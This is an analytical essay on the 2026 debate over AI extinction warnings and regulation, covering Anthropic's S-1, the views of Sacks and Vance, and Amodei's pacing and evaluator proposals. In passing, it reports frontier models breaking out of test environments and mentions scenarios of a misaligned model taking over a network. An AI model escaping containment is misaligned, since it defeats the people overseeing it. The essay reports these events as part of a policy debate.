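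These statements are some years old, but the split is informative. Most of the people who warn founded companies to build very powerful AI, and people who think AI will be very powerful are more likely to found such companies. That explains the pattern without assuming the warnings are advertising. A critic could reply that a young company needs to look important and Microsoft doesn't. If that were the reason, the warnings should have grown as the young companies looked for money, but Altman's faded for years. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an interview in late 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. The trend was not smooth, since he signed the extinction statement in May 2023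 and backed a slowdown in September 2026, but it still doesn't look like a sales campaign.

The fear is also much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning about machines with badly chosen purposes in 1960. Ball's subtitle describes doom as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", but he cites Bostrom's book and Hawking's prophecies as earlier examples, and neither man was selling AI. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall telling Altman and Musk before OpenAI's founding that starting it seemed foolish. They also recall advising Amodei against scaling models up before he joined OpenAI.

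The industry did not invent the warnings about AI risk, though it may have made use of them. Altman and Musk heard the warnings and founded OpenAI anyway, with safety as its stated purpose.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its S-1, the filing a company must make with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The filing is a useful test of motive because it is meant to help sell those shares. If talk of danger attracts investors, Anthropic had a strong reason to include it.

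Anthropic's IPO filing devotes a lot of space to risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, whose owner has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

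The length of the risk section is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers list every risk they can think of. US law requires companies to disclose the risks to an investment, and shareholders can sue if a company omits a serious one. Much of the section covers ordinary matters such as computing costs and keeping staff.

The filing's wording is more revealing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company have raised "concerns" that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It did not say that it shares the concerns or how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. Amodei has been much blunter in his own name, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1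 risk factors include human extinction*. In the filing, Anthropic describes the power of its technology in terms of the benefits, predicting a greater transformation than industrialisation or electricity brought.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the danger very seriously, complained after reading the filing closely that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The advertising claim predicts the opposite. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. This is normal for a prospectus, which is written for people buying shares, but it means that extinction appears there mainly as something that could hurt the business.

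A milder version of the advertising claim holds up. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its focus on safety. A company that markets itself as careful benefits when customers believe carelessness is dangerous. Anthropic needs them worried enough to choose its model, Claude, over a rival's, but not so worried that they stop buying AI.

This reputation has also had drawbacks. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about how customers use AI and had little to do with extinction. But Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns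 of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The part of the filing most awkward for Anthropic concerns recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave in September as a reason to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also finds that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does. This shows that Amodei's fear has not so far outweighed the wish to win, but not that the fear is fake, because a frightened person in a race might behave this way. The founders can't blame pressure from new shareholders, because according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they keep 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders.

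### Rules that would shut out rivals

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. In 2023 Andreessen warned that the rules AI companies wanted could create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*). He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they wanted the trade. Andreessen compared sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists and AI companies' chief executives to the bootleggers.

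In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan argues that a handful of companies are using fear "to lock everyone else out of the technology". Huang made a similar claim in June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever having said so.

Rules that cost every firm the same amount commonly protect the largest firms, which may support such rules for that reason. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $5 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, so it would take in that much in about forty minutes. A startup with yearly revenue of $20 million would lose a quarter of it.

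Whether a rule favors large AI companies over smaller ones depends on whom it covers. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for frontier companies, which are his own company and its largest rivals. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model would not have to pay for one. The pause and ban that Sanders wants would hurt the leading companies most.

Companies' responses to an actual bill are better evidence than their statements about regulation in general. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few startups could have reached that threshold. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after winning amendments, and the governor vetoed it. If large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out small competitors, most of them passed up a good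 chance to get it. That motive fits Anthropic a little better, since it supported the bill after getting changes, but the bill would have bound Anthropic too.

The capture claim is stronger for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run or alter the model. Once people have copies, the developer can't monitor how they use the model, block dangerous requests or withdraw a version that goes wrong, as a closed company can. If a law makes developers responsible for what users do later, a closed company can comply at some expense, but an open developer may have to stop publishing. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open models, made this objection to SB 1047.

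So a rule can be well designed against a real danger and still bring business to the closed companies. A ban on releasing certain models would have this effect, but embedded evaluators alone would not, because they can inspect an open model before its release as easily as a closed one. The ban would also be hard to apply evenly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), points to competition from open Chinese models that will probably answer whatever a user asks. Congress cannot send evaluators into Chinese laboratories. It could forbid American companies to host the Chinese models, but American makers of closed models would then gain customers.

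Common limits on speed could freeze the industry in its present order, because a company in the lead stays there if everyone slows down together. That is a good reason for someone other than the leaders to set the limits, and Dave Karpf, a political scientist, objects to the industry setting its own pace at all. But a company that truly feared a race would also ask for limits that bind everyone, so support for common rules doesn't show whether a company is sincere or self-interested. Its motives can show in the details, such as whether it still supports a rule once lawmakers exempt small rivals or add penalties that would hurt it.

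### Whether doom distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Bender and their co-authors claimed that the warnings are a distraction in their reply to the 2023 open letter. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, made the same claim that year in Berlin, where Meyer heard her contrast theoretical threats with bias, disinformation and surveillance. Karl Bode (2026) repeated it in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, a week after Coxon resigned. Bode thinks the press missed the deadlier story, that America's public-interest regulators no longer function while companies use automation to deny people health care and weaken organised labour.

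Bode weakens his case by treating the warnings as a claim that software will become conscious. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes posts by Coxon about systems that can "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, and a program doesn't need to be conscious to do that. Bode accepts that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. But the point about regulators holds whether or not he is right about extinction.

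The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

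Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed after people read the extinction headlines.

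| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| AI can cause them (1 to 10) | — | — | +0.14 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven changes, the −0.42, is a fall. It just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested (adjusted P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the rises, only the +0.18 passed the same test, so there isn't good evidence that warnings of doom raise concern about present harms either. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

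*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 blog post, quotes Hoes calling the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and notes that any bias she had would have pushed against this result.

The experiments still test only part of the claim. The control group read nothing, but on a real front page a story about extinction replaces another story. Participants answered a survey after reading five headlines, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a Senate committee has limited time, and a morning spent on superintelligence can't be used to examine benefit systems that wrongly cut people off. Lawmakers have few staff, hear from lobbyists, and respond to whatever is in the news that week. The public's concern about bias could therefore hold steady while bills about bias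 failed in committee.

Testing the claim about lawmakers would require comparing hearings, bills and enforcement budgets before and after a burst of alarm such as September's, and working out what would have happened without it. Nobody cited here has done this. Lawsuits over present harms, at least, can proceed without lawmakers' attention.

It is also unclear how much talk of extinction moves people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argues that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. The paper was published ten months before Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, so its claim about extinction may need revising.

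Some critics go further and conclude that people should stop discussing extinction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An editor who wants to drop the subject therefore has to show that extinction is very unlikely, and present harms, however serious, are not evidence of that.

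### What a speaker's interest can show

A profit motive makes an executive's warning about AI weaker evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence against danger. Suppose the executive would give the warning whether or not the danger was real. Then the warning carries no information, and someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 5% beforehand should still think it is 5%. Lowering it to 1% would make sense only if executives were more likely to warn when there was no danger. If the executive is somewhat more likely to warn when the danger is real (say 90% likely, compared with 60% when it is not), the 5% should rise to about 7%.

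Finding a motive is only a reason to check what someone says. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. Samrat X and Sharma hold that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone, a position they think people overlook.

Motive matters more when a speaker asks for trust. Duncan separates the claim that certain people should be in charge of AI safety from the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. Checking those people's records is a fair response to the first claim, as it would be with any job applicant. Duncan thinks the second claim is wildly overconfident and argues against it on its merits. When Anthropic asks the public to believe that it will handle dangerous models responsibly, its plans for self-improvement and its stock-market value are relevant, but they have no bearing on whether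 a misaligned model could take over a network.

Ball also complains, fairly, that interviewers assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. They know more than most people about how models behave in training, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how power grids fail and how governments respond in an emergency, and they have no special knowledge of either.

The same test applies to people who play the danger down. The market value of Huang's company, Nvidia, rose from about $420 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, and a slowdown would mean fewer chip sales. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, which would have to follow any new rules. LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings,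 because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't refute Amodei's, but they do mean that Huang's lack of worry deserves about as much weight as a frontier company's alarm.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests, or bring no obvious gain, deserve more weight. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission and a critic of large technology companies, said that year that she put the chance of AI killing everyone at perhaps 15%, and called herself an optimist. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such estimates and have no model or chips to sell, so money does not explain why they disagree with Hinton and Khan.

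## The view that builders should act themselves instead of asking for regulation

David Sacks and JD Vance answered the companies by arguing that if the people building AI are frightened of it, they should stop or make it safe, and that they need nobody's permission to do either. This argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

### Sacks: safety is an ordinary duty

Sacks replied to Amodei's essay on X on Sunday 13 September, the day after it appeared. Constantin quotes him as telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". In an interview clip that Wallstreetcn summarised, he called the two companies a duopoly because they lead in market share, revenue growth and model capabilities.

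In an interview on 14 September, which ifeng's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reports from Bloomberg, Sacks said that making a product safe is a basic obligation of the company that sells it. It seemed to him that AI companies were bargaining, and he said they should not offer to meet that obligation in exchange for immunity from antitrust law or from liability. He agreed with Lina Khan, who had posted that AI companies are liable for their models as products and could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe ones. Although they agree about liability, Khan takes the risk of extinction seriously, while Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the alarm was "becoming a panic".

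Sacks thinks lawsuits and customers already discipline the companies. If a hospital buys an AI agent that deletes patient records, it can sue the developer and switch to a rival, and other hospitals will hear about it. These pressures work better for lost records than for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

He also fears that an approval process would replace these lawsuits, and he has some grounds for this in American law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after a full review. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue a drug maker even though the agency had approved the drug's label. The rulings differed largely because of what Congress had written into the law on devices. Congress could therefore require approval for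 AI models and keep the right to sue.

It isn't clear that Amodei wanted to give up that right. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson sides with Sacks in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column he says Anthropic's own model, Claude, mostly wrote. The column finds it suspicious that Amodei's essay never mentions product liability, because audits cost a large company little while liability grows with what its products do. The cost argument is reasonable, but omitting liability from an essay doesn't amount to asking for immunity from it.

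### Whether the companies need an antitrust waiver

Amodei did want help with antitrust law. He thought it would be useful for the government "to mediate or at least enable" talks between rivals about safety and pace. Sacks answered that nobody had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

He is right about a company that slows down by itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, applies to agreements between separate firms, so it doesn't cover a company that decides alone to delay its model. But Sacks had told two competitors to agree not to build something, and such an agreement can violate Section 1.

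The consumers who brought September's antitrust suit took this view. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. They may well lose, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that rivals behaving alike is not enough. Chief executives who endorse an essay on social media have not obviously agreed to anything. Still, the suit shows why a cautious company lawyer might want a waiver before the company signs the agreement Sacks suggested.

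### Whether METR is independent

Sacks also complained about METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Amodei had named it as the sort of group that should have staff inside each company. The Patriot Post quotes Sacks as writing that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Sacks also wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, people would know it was another bid for regulatory capture.

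The arrangement has since begun and produced some evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access and that the company could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions. In November METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. A captive evaluator would probably not embarrass its host on the subject Amodei had used to argue for a slowdown, so soon after the company had filed to sell shares. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust, so financial and personal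 ties matter.

### Vance: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

Vance made a similar case on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks helped start. As Times of Oman quotes him, he asked why people at the frontier of AI were throwing up their hands over the Frankenstein they had built and proposing "a one-world governance structure". He told them to stop building it or, if it was too late for that, to build defences and give them to the companies that asked.

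"One-world governance" overstates what Amodei had proposed, since agreements between governments fall well short of a world government. The rest of Vance's advice covers two different situations. Stopping helps if the dangerous system does not exist yet and nobody else is about to build it, while defences help if it already exists or soon will. Vance did not say which situation he thought the country was in, and a company has to decide that before it can follow his advice.

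He spoke more kindly of Amodei than Sacks did. He said that everyone he knew described Amodei as "very earnest", and that the belief was neither cynical nor "about regulatory capture". But on 14 September, in the "trojan horse" remark that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted that day, he had told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging for regulation.

These remarks are compatible because one is about a man and the other is about an industry, and a sincere person can ask for a rule that would also help his company. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) thinks that the call for pacing may be sincere but would also help the leading companies strategically by giving them time to deal with the backlog that rapid advances leave behind.

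### Who gets the defensive tools

Vance also accused Anthropic of withholding protection. He said its newest models included a "cyber hacking tool" and that companies desperate to defend themselves against it were "being denied access". He didn't name any of these companies in the remarks Times of Oman quotes.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) recounts how Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, its best hacking model, when it introduced the model in April, citing a leap in hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Such a programme makes sense because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the bank has to repair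 every serious flaw before the thief finds one. Restricting access gives the selected defenders a head start, but everyone else has to wait.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. This slightly weakens Vance's complaint, because an early general release might have helped attackers more than defenders. Attackers have to turn a flaw into a break-in, while defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws. Defenders do lose something without the model, because a working attack shows them which flaws to repair first.

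By the time Vance spoke, the restriction was also looser than he implied. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Legitimate defenders could still trigger the safeguards, because a request to break into one's own network looks much like a request to break into someone else's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic said cybersecurity organisations could apply for Mythos, the version without Fable's strong safeguards.

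The complaint is hard to reconcile with Vance's main argument. Anthropic held back a product it considered too dangerous for general sale when no law required it to, which is what he and Sacks say a responsible builder should do. Vance could answer that he wants only defenders to have the model, but then somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. At present Anthropic decides, including for companies whose networks its product puts at risk. Anyone who dislikes that arrangement has a reason to want a public rule about access.

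### The argument in steps

Sacks and Vance never set out their reasoning formally, but their argument is roughly the one below. The note after each premise names a critic who rejects it, if there is one.

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so nobody will build superintelligence soon if they don't. *Amodei rejects this: he wants limits on every frontier company and, eventually, agreements with authoritarian governments.*
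2. Both companies can slow down now, without a waiver or a new law. *The antitrust plaintiffs reject this for any slowdown that competitors agree on together.*
3. A company that sells a product has a duty to make it safe, and deserves nothing in return for doing so. *None of the critics here rejects this.*
4. Lawsuits and customers already punish a company that neglects the duty. *Coxon rejects this: he thinks competition pushes companies to carry on despite the hazards they see.*
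5. An antitrust waiver or an approval process would mainly protect the leading companies. *Sanders rejects this: he wants the government to pause AI development, which would hurt those companies most.*
6. Therefore Anthropic and OpenAI should make their products safe or slow down, and the government should give them neither a waiver nor an approval process.

The conclusion joins two claims that need different support. The first is that the companies should act, which follows from their duty to make products safe, even if they cannot prevent superintelligence by themselves. The second is that the government should hold back, which depends on whether pressure from lawsuits and customers is enough and whether new rules would mostly protect the leading companies. A critic can therefore accept everything Sacks says about duty and still want regulation.

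Mark Zuckerberg shares Sacks's view of builders' duty. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that on 16 September he said each company must ensure that its own technology is safe, and that he kept Meta out of the calls for a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes other technology leaders bristling at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves. Their support is awkward for Sacks's claim about the frontier, because Meta would have made no promise to slow down even if Anthropic and OpenAI did. Whether one or two companies can usefully slow down while others continue is a large, separate question.

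A company can also act and ask for rules at the same time. A factory owner may fit guards to every machine and still support a law requiring them, partly because a careless competitor could otherwise undercut the factory's prices. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a long text calling for mandatory national safety requirements, as Huamani reports, and Altman then said the company would not wait for Washington. Amodei has since published a second essay that, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, sets out five things AI legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic has already taken by itself.

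In September, Sacks could fairly have complained that AI companies were asking for regulation more than they were acting themselves. On 16 September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody had named a model that would be delayed by the new caution. Within two weeks, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI did this without a waiver or a new law, so a company can hold back at least one release as Sacks recommends.

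### "If you believe this, stop" and "there is no danger"

Sacks can call the alarm a panic and still tell Amodei to act on his own convictions, just as an atheist can tell a neighbour not to work on Sundays if the neighbour thinks it is a sin.

It is harder to base government policy on the two statements together. Only the neighbour suffers for working if the neighbour is right about sin, but people who never believed Amodei could die if he is right about AI. Suppose the owner of a fireworks warehouse tells a city official that it might explode. The official should tell him to move the fireworks, but should also send an inspector, because the safety of the people next door depends on the warehouse, whatever its owner believes. The official could reasonably skip the inspection only with good grounds for thinking the owner was wrong.

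By his own account, Sacks has few such grounds. On 13 September he wrote that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories, which is a reason to send someone in to look. He seemed to accept this on 14 September, when he said in an interview reported by ifeng that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea, provided the auditors had no cosy ties to any AI company. His position was then coherent. He doubted the danger, told those who believed in it to act, and was willing to have auditors check.

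Vance's position has a different difficulty, because he told the companies to stop but also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. ifeng's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026) reports him insisting on both. That lead would shrink if the leading American companies stopped. He can hold both views if he doubts that they are building a Frankenstein. In that case, "stop" is mainly a challenge, meant to show that people who believed their own warnings would behave differently. It is a weak test of belief, because a frightened person may keep building out of a conviction that somebody worse will do it otherwise, whether or not that conviction morally excuses them.

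Trump has less need for the conditional argument because he denied the danger outright. On 13 September he said that the things people were hyping would not happen, and that whoever wins in AI wins.

### How their positions changed

Sacks took a harder line on 16 September, two days after welcoming audit standards. Speaking by video at a Politico event, he blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage for a "fear-mongering playbook", according to Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. He repeated that developers would be liable if problems arose, but said that no new regulation was needed. He may have meant only that existing liability law covers most of the problem. But a standard that companies must meet is new regulation, and without one he has no obvious way to find out what is happening in the laboratories.

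Vance became more dismissive, though less abruptly. On 2 September, before Coxon resigned, he said he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around AI (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). In mid-September he told reporters that AI obviously carried risks as well as benefits and that any rules should be prudent. By 2 October he was comparing the furore over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with the official response to COVID-19 (Vedomosti, 2026, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*). Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls his stance a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. That is a guess about ambition, but "half-skeptical" fairly describes what Vance said in September. The pandemic comparison is a different kind of argument from the one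 about Frankenstein. COVID-19 was a real danger, and critics of the official response mostly argue that governments did more harm than good in fighting it. Someone can hold the same view of AI regulation without believing that the builders have everything under control.

Rozen reports that on 14 September Trump called the executives' request for federal rules a "hoax". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at an event, and said the push to slow AI was politically motivated. Fifteen days later he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies. The accord fits the view that builders should police themselves, since it isn't legally binding. But Trump also planned a board to oversee AI safety, although he had said that a smart president was the only guardrail the country needed.

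## The view that responsibility calls for binding rules

Dario Amodei accepts that Anthropic must make its own products safe, as Sacks and Vance demand. He also wants binding rules, because one careless company could put the public at risk even if the others behaved well. In November 2026 he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

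People who want binding rules disagree about how far the rules should go and who should write them. Amodei and some other founders ask for government testing and, more recently, for limits on the pace of AI development. The political scientist Dave Karpf wants public authorities to set that pace because he thinks founders shouldn't have that power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and two members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban it.

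### Testing AI like aircraft

Until 2026, Amodei mostly asked for transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained why he had not asked for more. He feared that early rules would miss the real dangers, as had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. Requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not covered. Such mistakes are harder to fix in law than in a company's own policy, because a legislature may need years to amend a law.

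Because of Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic restricted in April, he concluded that the dangers were now clear enough to regulate. He compared frontier models to cars, drugs and aircraft, and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. The rules would also apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the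 results, hire an independent evaluator to review them, and protect their models from theft. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic had its own reason to want those safeguards, since in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

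The aircraft comparison makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, so the maker has to show that it is safe. Anthropic asked for the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases, and suggested that policymakers might begin with a less strict approach. That seems to leave the government to show that a model is dangerous. The FAA's record also shows why it matters who does the testing. It let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Amodei would allow private organisations to test models under government licence. They would be separate from the developer but might still depend on its fees.

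### What Altman and Hassabis want

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for regulation, and OpenAI published its plan for federal rules eight days before Anthropic did. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out, so a company could release a model that its evaluator thought dangerous.

Sam Altman has changed his mind about binding rules more than once. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models and be able to take a licence away. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which he agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and wrote that this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. His support for regulation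 is hard to rely on until he says whether a regulator should be able to refuse a release.

Demis Hassabis, who backed the September call, has long wanted an international body to oversee AI. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that governments could start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. He said an international laboratory for AI safety might follow, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that would audit AI systems. The nuclear agency sets safety standards and inspects sites, but it can't shut down a country's programme. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency reports it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response. An AI agency built this way could report publicly that a company or country was breaking the rules, but it would depend on other governments to stop the violation.

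### Why slow down now and not in 2023

In September Amodei shifted his proposals from testing models to slowing their improvement. As a first step, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators continuing access. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Without them, nobody outside a company that promised to slow down would know whether it had.

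The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreement difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them. The embedded evaluators were the only part Anthropic could commit to by itself.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have given researchers extra time but nothing useful to do with it. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world and could do little deception or hacking, so he compares alignment work on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

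This is a good argument about research, but the people who signed the 2023 letter also wanted to give governments time to prepare. They asked developers to use the pause to work with policymakers on oversight, which didn't require more capable models. In June Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act and that even the new proposals were at least a year behind the technology. An earlier start would have helped with that. He could answer that rules written in 2023 would have addressed the wrong dangers, but lawmakers could have begun hiring experts and setting up an agency without knowing exactly which dangers would appear.

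### The five principles of November

Pacing was a popular idea by November, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows what that means". On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave his own answer in the form of five principles for a federal law. A frontier company would have to:

1. assess the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public;
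2. submit its models to testing by a government agency or a licensed outside organisation, and obey if the government blocks a release, a training run or internal use;
3. give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have;
4. wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones;
5. hold back a model that reaches a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

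The June proposal dealt mainly with releases. The November proposal would also cover models still inside the company, because a model can be dangerous before its release. It can help build its successor, or break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer.

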